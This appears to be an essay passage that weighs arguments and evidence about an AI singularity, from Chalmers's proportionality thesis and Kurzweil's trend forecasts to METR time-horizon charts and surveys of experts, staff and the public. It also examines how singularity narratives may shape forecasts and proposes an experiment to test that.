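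Economic growth has a similar history. Slate Star Codex Abridged's *1960*, a reposted essay, points out that a Roman, a medieval Burgundian or a Victorian who extended the growth of their own time would each have predicted a singularity in the early 21st century. The trend had held since the Stone Age, but it broke within a few decades of the predicted date. One analyst fitted a curve of this kind to METR's data, but those data cover only seven years and are a much weaker basis for predicting a date.

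### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers wrote the most careful version of the feedback argument in *The Singularity* (Chalmers 2010). He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His "defeaters" are disasters, lack of motivation, deliberate prevention, and anything else that stops people or machines from using abilities they have. The argument goes:

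1. There will be AI within centuries, absent defeaters.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades, absent defeaters.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI++.

Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, which people could in principle copy, and that evolution produced intelligence without foresight. The second premise depends on how people build the AI, because people can improve a learning algorithm, but a perfect copy of a brain is only as clever as the brain.

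The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which requires what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the one that designed it, intelligence grows more than a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never reaches 22%.

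The thesis is about generations, so a forecast in years needs an assumption about how long each generation takes. Chalmers discusses a "speed explosion", which the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described in 1985. If machines double their speed with every two years of work, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one because they work twice as fast, and the next takes six months. Growth is hyperbolic, with infinitely many doublings fitting into four years. Chalmers agrees that physics rules out a real infinity, but his conclusion requires only that the limits be far above human level.

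He doesn't use a trend to predict when any of this will happen. He thought software was the bottleneck, so he considered hardware trends a poor guide. In 2010 he said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, though he put its chance before 2100 at somewhat over half. The strongest form of the feedback argument is thus compatible with slow progress today, and a steep line on METR's chart is not evidence that the proportionality thesis holds for machines far above human level.

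Chalmers also recognized the problem with scales that Lewis raises about AI benchmarks. If the thesis is true on one measure of intelligence, it is false on another, such as the logarithm of the first. He therefore shows that the argument works with any ability that helps produce systems with more of that ability, and suggests programming as an example. This version is easier to test, and METR's assessment of Anthropic is an early attempt to measure such a feedback loop.

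### Whose milestones?

Kurzweil's broadest trend runs from the origin of life to the internet. His 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, charts major events over that period, and the gaps between them shrink steadily towards the present. To answer the charge that he had chosen events to fit the trend, he plotted lists that other people had drawn up.

Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, writes in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis 2012) that he collected this data himself and that parts of it were weak. One list came without dates, so he added them. Another consisted of his own guesses, and the other lists heavily influenced both. One source was a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online.

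Modis's analysis of the lists also builds in the acceleration. He defined a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and assumed that all milestones are equally important. The change each one brings is therefore a constant divided by the time until the next, so milestones count as rapid change simply because someone listed them close together.

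People also remember recent events better. If they list equal numbers of milestones from 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000 and 1,000 to 10,000 years ago, the gaps between milestones shrink in proportion to their distance from the present, and the chart points to a singularity at about the time someone draws it. Modis raises this possibility himself. A woman had told him Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the internet, and he wondered whether anyone would have heard of either in a thousand years.

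He fitted two curves to the milestones. The exponential predicted the next one in 2009 and the one after in 2015, with new milestones arriving every six days by 2022. The logistic curve (the S-curve) predicted the next two in 2033 and 2078. He preferred the logistic, partly because nothing by 2012 looked like a new milestone. Many people would now nominate ChatGPT, released in 2022, which would mean the exponential's date was 13 years too early and the logistic's 11 years too late.

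Modis replied to Kurzweil that the chain of S-curves is itself bounded by a larger S-curve, which also flattens. That is possible, but nobody can find the larger curve's ceiling from its early part. Modis's own forecasts of ceilings have a mixed record. Using data up to 1988, he correctly forecast that AIDS would level off at a little over 2% of American deaths in the 1990s. But he also expected the number of transistors on a chip to grow by less than a factor of eight after 2012. Intel's new chip that year, which he took as a sign of the slowdown, had 3.1 billion transistors. The largest chip in 2022 had 114 billion, 37 times as many.

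### The complexity brake

In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves criticised the trend argument in the essay *The Singularity Isn't Near*. They granted that hardware might keep improving exponentially, but said that human-level AI would need software based on a deep understanding of the mind, and that this understanding does not advance at a predictable rate. The more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to go further, an effect Allen and Greaves called the "complexity brake".

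Kurzweil replied that software had improved exponentially too, and that Allen overestimated how complicated the brain is. He argued that the human genome compresses to only about 50 million bytes, so the brain's design can't be more complicated than that. Its trillions of connections must therefore come from repeated simple rules and from learning.

Kurzweil and Allen both expected people to reach AI by studying the brain. Kurzweil called copying its design the most compelling route, and Allen thought this route would be slow. Allen was right that neuroscience would progress slowly, and it is still nowhere near a full account of the brain. But today's language models learned from text, and their developers didn't need such an account. Kurzweil's point about simple rules and learning does describe these models quite well.

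### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

The philosopher David Thorstad is willing to grant that machines may approach human intelligence, but *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) disputes that they would then improve at an accelerating rate until they were orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans. A claim that strong needs strong evidence, and he thinks the evidence for it is thin.

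Chalmers's main example for the proportionality thesis is Turing. He says Turing was only fairly slightly more able than an average person, yet Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is one case from the very start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer, so the example doesn't link intelligence to the ability to design computers.

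His best evidence against the thesis is that ideas get harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell 18-fold, and the industry kept Moore's law going only by spending far more on research. American regulators approved over forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s.

A defender of the feedback argument can accept all these figures, because machines that do research also add to the supply of researchers. In the equations above, this makes up for ideas getting harder to find when *p* is greater than 1. Whitfill and colleagues estimated that *p* was just below 1 for OpenAI, even when they counted research labour as the only input.

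Bottlenecks are a harder objection to answer. If a tenth of a process's running time can't be shortened, the process can never run more than ten times faster, however much the rest improves. The time needed to build chip factories and power stations and to finish experiments could set such limits. Chalmers anticipates part of this objection in his article. He allows for diminishing returns, but replies that a modest gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would still have some of the effects of an explosion.

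Thorstad's argument from chess is weaker. Exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess ratings, which he takes as a sign that intelligence grows much more slowly than its inputs. But chess ratings are logarithmic, so the same gains can equally be described as exponential.

His argument is strong against growth that continues through many orders of magnitude, but much weaker against a large acceleration that lasts a few years and then meets a bottleneck. Such an acceleration could still make forecasts based on today's trend far too low.

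### How the dates have turned out

Good thought it more likely than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000. In 1996, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expected a singularity by 2021, based on hardware trends. He later disowned both the date and the reasoning. The period Vinge predicted ends in four years.

Kurzweil has made far more predictions than the others, and their measured accuracy depends heavily on who is judging. In 2010 he reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 from his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and rated 86% of them correct, 115 entirely and 12 essentially. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, had volunteers grade the predictions for the same year, and they put the share nearer half. When Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, the volunteers judged more than half of them plainly false.

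Several forecasts in the 2001 essay have also come due, or nearly so:

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Supercomputers match the brain, at 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, by 2010 | The fastest machines reached that speed in 2012 or 2013 |
| $1,000 of computing matches the brain between about 2020 and 2023 | In 2023, $1,000 bought about a hundredth of that |
| Computers read and understand documents by themselves in the 2010s | Language models could do this well by the early 2020s |
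| Robots the size of blood cells can scan a brain from the inside by 2030 | Nobody is close |

The $1,000 figure comes from a leading graphics card of the time, which cost $1,599 and could do about 330 trillion low-precision calculations per second, the kind neural networks use. On Kurzweil's curve, a factor of 100 takes about six years. But the price of computing has fallen more slowly than he predicted, so the delay is longer than that.

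His forecast for hardware, where he had the most data, was therefore too optimistic, while his forecast for reading was only a few years out. Reading became possible because AI companies bought the computing power they needed long before it was cheap, spending far more than anyone had spent on a single program. Price trends could not have predicted that spending.

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept his two most famous dates, 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the Singularity. The 2029 date is 18 years earlier than the median date that AI researchers gave in 2023 for machines outperforming people at every task. It looks much less eccentric than it did in 2005, now that AI can solve famous problems in mathematics. But according to *Machines of Loving Grace*, Kurzweil expects the AI of 2029 to match people at everything, including physical work. In the summer of 2026, Brooks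 could not find a robot that had reliably helped an elderly person out of bed.

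## Do Singularity narratives change what people infer from the same evidence?

Kurzweil's admirers and critics have looked at the same curves for two decades and still disagree about what comes next. Some scholars attribute the disagreement to stories that people already believe. A Singularity narrative presents today's progress as leading to a Singularity, so someone who accepts it may see a rising curve as the final stage before that expected event.

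### The same present, two futures

Anthropic has published some of the clearest evidence that people can agree about what AI does now and disagree about where it is going. For *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked 10,980 American adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees mostly the same questions in August 2026. They asked when AI would be able to match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, from everyday emails to a Nobel-level discovery, whether or not anyone would use it for those tasks.

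TecnoAndroid's Italian article *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that about a quarter of Anthropic staff and about a quarter of the public thought AI could already design, run and publish a scientific study. But nine in ten staff expected it to do so by 2027, compared with 38% of the public. Similarly, 91% of staff and 39% of the public expected AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Depending on the task, between 19% and 40% of the public thought AI would never manage it, compared with at most 2% of staff.

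The public's figures exclude people who answered "don't know", according to the Korean summary *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). These people made up 12% to 21% of respondents, depending on the question, so including them would lower the 39% to between 31% and 34%. Staff had no "don't know" option, though they could skip a question.

The two groups reasoned alike about jobs. In both, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues think the groups have had different experiences of AI, rather than holding different theories of the labour market.

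Experience explains part of the gap. Staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their work by 2030, while American workers expected 28%. The figure was 40% among Americans in computing, engineering and science who use AI regularly, so comparing staff with the people most like them narrows the gap by 12 of its 47 points, or about a quarter. Better tools may explain some of the rest. IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*, a Chinese news report, reports that staff have larger budgets for AI and often try models before release.

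TecnoAndroid objects that if better access explained the gap, the groups should also disagree about the present, and they mostly don't. This is a good point, but it overlooks that staff who have watched several unreleased models arrive in a year have evidence about the rate of improvement that outsiders lack. METR later found that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast as before.

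A Singularity narrative could explain what remains, but so could two more ordinary causes. People who expect rapid progress are more likely to apply for a job at Anthropic, and people who own part of an AI company have a financial reason to be hopeful about it. The survey can't separate these explanations because everyone answered it only once, after the staff had joined.

Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, told reporters that the company is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in using AI, so what happens inside it may foreshadow what happens elsewhere. That may prove right, but it assumes that everyone's use of AI will change in the same way and that Anthropic's staff are only further along, which is what the two groups disagree about.

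### Forecasters given the same questions

The Forecasting Research Institute has a better test because its panel answers the same carefully worded questions repeatedly. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, it asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in April and May 2026 to predict METR's 80% time horizon, which was then 1.5 hours at its longest. The groups' median forecasts for the end of the year nearly agreed, but their dates for an eight-hour horizon were up to nine years apart. The last column below shows when the horizon would reach eight hours if the growth in each group's 2026 forecast continued.

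| Group | Horizon at end of 2026 | Median date for 8 hours | 8 hours at the group's own 2026 pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | Autumn 2027 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | Autumn 2027 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | End of 2027 |

The public expected the horizon to double in about eight months and then grow less than threefold over the next ten years. Growth could slow that sharply, but the slowdown would have to begin almost exactly at the start of 2027. More likely, people answered the near-term question by looking at the trend and the long-term one by asking themselves when a machine could do a day's work. This suggests that beliefs about the future influence answers more when a question names a milestone.

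The panel also shows how people responded to the same nine months of news. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, its members rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which credit cards are a 7 and the rise of humans is a 10. Among those who answered both times, the average rose by 0.20 for experts, 0.39 for superforecasters and 0.07 for the public. The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17, while the gap between experts and the public widened a little. Experts and superforecasters both follow AI closely, so we would expect their ratings to converge if they depended mostly on evidence. The public's ratings may have changed less because the public saw less of that evidence.

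People can also make similar forecasts for opposite reasons. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes an earlier round in which some panellists saw the rush to build data centres as a sign of a bubble, while others thought improving AI agents would let companies raise revenue without hiring. Their forecasts were still similar. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. That much uncertainty leaves room for narratives to influence an expert's forecast.

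Forecasting questions can themselves supply a narrative. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum complains in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* that one question offered only slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030, with no option for anyone who expected less progress than in the slow scenario.

The institute also had 22 people with opposing views argue about AI risk for weeks to find out why they disagreed (Rosenberg, 2025, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*). One side put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, the other at 0.12%, and neither moved much. According to Vox's *Why can't anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024), they differed mainly over the long-term future and who bears the burden of proof. The sceptics said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds, but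 theoretical arguments would not. Because the two sides disagree about what counts as evidence, more data about present systems will only partly settle the dispute.

### What scholars think the stories do

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, thinks popular books on AI adopted the plot of ancient apocalypses. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), he compares the books of Moravec and Kurzweil with Jewish and Christian texts such as the Book of Revelation. In those texts, God will soon defeat evil and give the faithful perfect bodies in a new world. In Moravec's and Kurzweil's books, evolution will soon free people from bodies that forget and die, and their minds will live on in machines.

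The ending is certain in both versions, and that certainty could affect a forecast. Someone who already believes that machines will surpass us takes Moore's law as evidence only about when it will happen, so a curve that levels off wouldn't make them doubt that it will.

Geraci contrasts America with Japan, where, he argues, Shinto and Buddhism make it natural to see spirit in manufactured objects. Shinto priests sometimes led ceremonies before early factory robots began work, and people welcomed robots without expecting machines to free them from their bodies. He has good evidence that the apocalyptic story had spread in America, from *Rolling Stone* to government reports, but he doesn't test whether it changed anyone's forecasts.

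Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh (2026), in *Prophetic memory*, extend the argument to today's AI leaders, whose posts and interviews they compare with the words of the Hebrew prophets. Both groups warn of disaster, offer a way through it, and ask people to listen to them in particular. The three scholars think the biblical pattern gives the AI leaders' statements force even though none of the leaders refers to it. But an influence that nobody notices is hard to confirm by reading those statements, so one would have to study the listeners.

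#### Which chart to look at

Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, who study science and society, introduced the idea of a sociotechnical imaginary in 2009. It is a vision of a desirable future that a society shares, that its institutions support, and that people expect technology to deliver. They compared nuclear power in the United States and South Korea, where similar reactors led to quite different policies. American officials saw their task as containing a dangerous technology, while South Korean officials saw reactors as a means of national development.

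Applied to AI, the idea suggests that a shared vision affects which measurements people treat as important. People who expect general machine intelligence would see a steep chart of software tasks as a measure of progress toward it. The time-horizon chart has been called the new Moore's law, but METR's optimization records, which show no clear acceleration, have not. People also have good reasons to prefer the steeper chart, since software matters a great deal to AI companies and the time horizon covers many kinds of task.

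#### Money that keeps the trend going

Sociologists of expectations study how people act on forecasts. In the 1990s Harro van Lente described how promises turn into requirements. Engineers promise a result, funders plan around it, and the engineers then have to deliver it or lose their place. Moore's law is the standard example. From the 1990s the chip industry published roadmaps setting out which improvements it would need and when. Each company planned to meet them because it assumed its rivals would, so belief in the trend helped to keep it going.

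AI may work in the same way. The Week's *Anthropic* reports that the company raised $81 billion in its flotation in November 2026, and quotes a journalist's view that the company will spend the money on compute to reach recursive self-improvement before its rivals. If a convincing story led investors to pay for twice as much training compute, the time horizon would be 2^0.454 ≈ 1.37 times as long by Whitfill and colleagues' estimate, a gain equal to about two months of progress at the recent pace. Extra compute for experiments would add more.

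Forecasters should treat this effect as real. A story can make a forecast more accurate, rather than bias it, by helping to bring about what it predicts. The effect has limits, though. The chip industry also expected clock speeds to keep rising, but they stopped rising in 2004.

Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) uses the term "deep hype" for a promise that keeps drawing money over decades. Ordinary hype leads to disappointment within a few years, since people can check whether the product works. He argues that a promise to transform civilisation is so vague and distant that no single result can count against it, and that it suits venture capital, which seeks rare and enormous successes. If he is right, missed dates should do little to reduce investment. His evidence comes from how companies and investors talk about general AI, and continuing to invest after missed dates would also be reasonable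 for anyone who saw a small chance of a very large payoff.

### How METR's chart became a countdown

METR announced its measure in March 2025 under the title *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. The paper's title did not include the word "Software" until later. From the beginning, the chart also came with the researchers' own forecast of when AI would complete month-long tasks.

Forecasters then built on METR's curve. The AI Futures Project used it to predict when AI would reach its Automated Coder milestone. In January 2026 the venture capital firm Sequoia published *2026: This is AGI*, which extended the curve to predict agents that can reliably do a day's work by 2028, a year's by 2034 and a century's by 2037, although METR had no task longer than 30 hours.

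Anthropic, whose models were climbing the chart, described it in similar terms. *When AI builds itself* refers to METR's horizons as the length of task that models can "reliably complete on their own", although the best-known figure is for tasks that a model fails half the time. The page also has a timeline of AI's role at the company, from chatbots through coding agents to today's autonomous agents. The text says that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable", but the timeline's last entry is "20XX? Closing the loop", meaning models that build their successors.

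So people turned a 50% success rate on software tasks into reliable work of any kind, and read a trend line as leading to a particular endpoint. All of these changes make advanced AI seem closer, as one would expect if a story were guiding people's reading. But careless readers would make some of the same changes without any story, because people tend to drop details like "software" and "50%" when they summarise.

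The choice of unit probably mattered too. The axis is in hours, and people know what a day's or a month's work is, so they ask when the line will reach those points. The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen about as impressively, but a score of 174 doesn't correspond to anything in ordinary life. METR could have avoided some of the misreading with a duller unit, but far fewer people would have looked at the chart.

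### Testing for the influence of a story

Researchers have checked some of the predictions that follow from these claims. One is that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, named this the Maes–Garreau law, after two people who had noticed that forecasters tend to predict wonderful technologies will arrive just within their own lifetimes. We would expect this pattern if Geraci is right that the Singularity offers an escape from death.

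In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested whether people tend to predict that human-level AI will arrive just before their own expected deaths. They used a collection of 257 statements about AI's future made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. For the people whose ages they knew, they compared the predicted date with an estimate of when that person would die. The predicted dates did not cluster just before the expected deaths.

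Over a third of the predictions in the study put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. Experts' predictions hardly differed from non-experts', and recent predictions looked much like old ones that had already failed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that two decades appeals to forecasters because it is near enough to get attention and far enough away for unknown breakthroughs to happen. People seem to have chosen a number of years more than a date. A fixed number of years can't come from reading a trend, because twenty years of progress along a trend should bring the predicted date twenty years nearer.

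In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave median dates of 2050 (experts) and 2047 (superforecasters) for AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in all mainly non-physical work, assuming it comes before 2100. Those dates are 24 and 21 years away, inside the same band, though that may be a coincidence. The experts gave a quarter of their probability to dates before 2039 and a quarter to dates after 2065, so the median is a poor guide to what any one of them thinks.

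Armstrong and Sotala's data can't rule out other effects of a story. People who publish a date for human-level AI are likely to be those who expect it fairly soon, which by itself would produce an excess of near dates. AI Impacts later found that, in the same collection, researchers who worked on general AI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers. Anthropic's survey shows the same pattern, and in both cases it is hard to tell whether people chose the work because of their beliefs or formed those beliefs through the work.

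People also have a well-tested tendency to underestimate exponential growth, which works against the Singularity narrative. In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to continue exponentially growing series by intuition. If a pollution index reads 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years, it is growing about 2.7-fold each year and at that rate will reach about 22,000 five years later. It was not unusual for two-thirds of the participants to give less than a tenth of the right answer, and explaining exponential growth to them beforehand did not help.

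Exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate exponential growth, may explain why the public expects AI to reach an eight-hour horizon only in 2037. It would also make Anthropic's staff look extreme for extending a curve correctly. Even if people have this bias, the curve may not continue, and METR's usual chart avoids much of the problem by drawing exponential growth as a straight line. A sensible test would ask people for the same forecast with linear and logarithmic axes. During the Covid-19 pandemic, psychologists found that Americans underestimated how fast infections would grow, and that warning them about the mistake reduced it.

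Past forecasts give the most direct evidence on whether belief distorts how people read a trend. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines soon predicted benchmark scores about as well as other respondents. If a Singularity narrative made believers see steeper trends than the data support, their predictions should have been too high. The result suggests that any effect of the narrative comes later, when people decide what a high score means or how long the trend will last.

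### Other stories, other mistakes

A claim can resemble a religious one and still be true. Warnings about nuclear war also sound like the Book of Revelation, but nuclear weapons exist. Geraci accepts this, saying that the promises of AI's popular writers matter to society whether or not they are plausible. His comparison with religion is a reason to check an argument more carefully, but it can't replace the check. Chalmers's premises and METR's measurements have to be judged the same way regardless of who finds them appealing.

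Sceptics have narratives too. The best known is the story of the AI winters, two periods in the 1970s and the late 1980s when funding collapsed after researchers had promised too much. Someone who knows this history may expect each boom to end in a bust, and may take any disappointing month as the start of one. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many commentators took it as a sign that progress was stalling, and *The New Yorker* ran an article titled *What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* METR's chart showed no stall. GPT-5's horizon was 137 minutes, against 94 for o3 less than four months earlier. That is a doubling about every seven months, the same pace as METR's original trend.

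The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tell a calmer story in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity. Factory owners needed decades to profit from electric motors, because they first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace because, after a method is invented, building useful products with it and getting organisations to change are separate, slow steps. On this view, METR's chart tracks invention and gives little information about the later steps.

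Narayanan and Kapoor's account fits the low success rates of OpenAI's agents on real research work, and the fact that most of Brooks's successful forecasts concerned machines in streets and homes. But comparing AI to electricity is a choice, as is comparing it to the rise of humans, and choosing electricity assumes from the start that the effects will take decades. Narayanan and Kapoor are unusually open about this. They call their view a worldview, say that a worldview includes how people interpret evidence, and say that people who expect superintelligence have one too.

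Forecasters who are skeptical of a Singularity have also made the larger errors recently. They include the superforecasters who gave almost no chance to an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Their assumption that things would continue roughly as usual worked well on most questions but badly on that one.

### A study that could tell story from evidence

No experiment has shown that a Singularity narrative changes what a person infers from a given chart. The closest studies ask people with different outlooks to react to the same results. In METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), a pilot run with the Forecasting Research Institute, 8 experts and 10 superforecasters predicted how much AI progress would speed up, given several hypothetical findings about AI's ability to do research. The participants considered the same evidence, but they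 differed in their jobs and knowledge as well as their beliefs, so the pilot can't isolate the effect of beliefs.

A randomized experiment could test whether Singularity narratives change what people infer from the same evidence. Researchers could show everyone the same METR time-horizon chart after a short, randomly assigned text. Some people would read about an approaching intelligence explosion, some about the AI winters, some about electric motors, and some about a topic unrelated to AI. Everyone would then forecast the time horizon six and twelve months ahead, and estimate when AI will complete a month-long task and when it will be able to do most office work. If the texts changed the office-work dates but not the six-month forecasts, the stories would be affecting how people translate a time horizon into a real-world milestone. If they changed both, they would be affecting how people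 extrapolate the trend itself. Researchers could also score the six-month forecasts to see whether any of the stories improved them.

Such a study would not need to be large. If individual forecasts of the horizon typically differ by one and a half doublings, each group would need roughly 16 × (1.5/0.5)² = 144 people to have a good chance of detecting a shift of half a doubling. Running the study in both Japan and the United States would test Geraci's claim about religious background.

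Reading a story for a few minutes is a weak substitute for living with it for years, so a null result would not rule out slower effects. To detect those, researchers would have to follow people over time, for example by surveying applicants to AI companies before hiring and again a year later, including those who were turned down. If both groups expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 before hiring, the companies would be attracting people who already believed in one. If only those who were hired came to expect it, something they saw or heard at work would have changed their minds, and asking them about unreleased models would help show which of the two it was.
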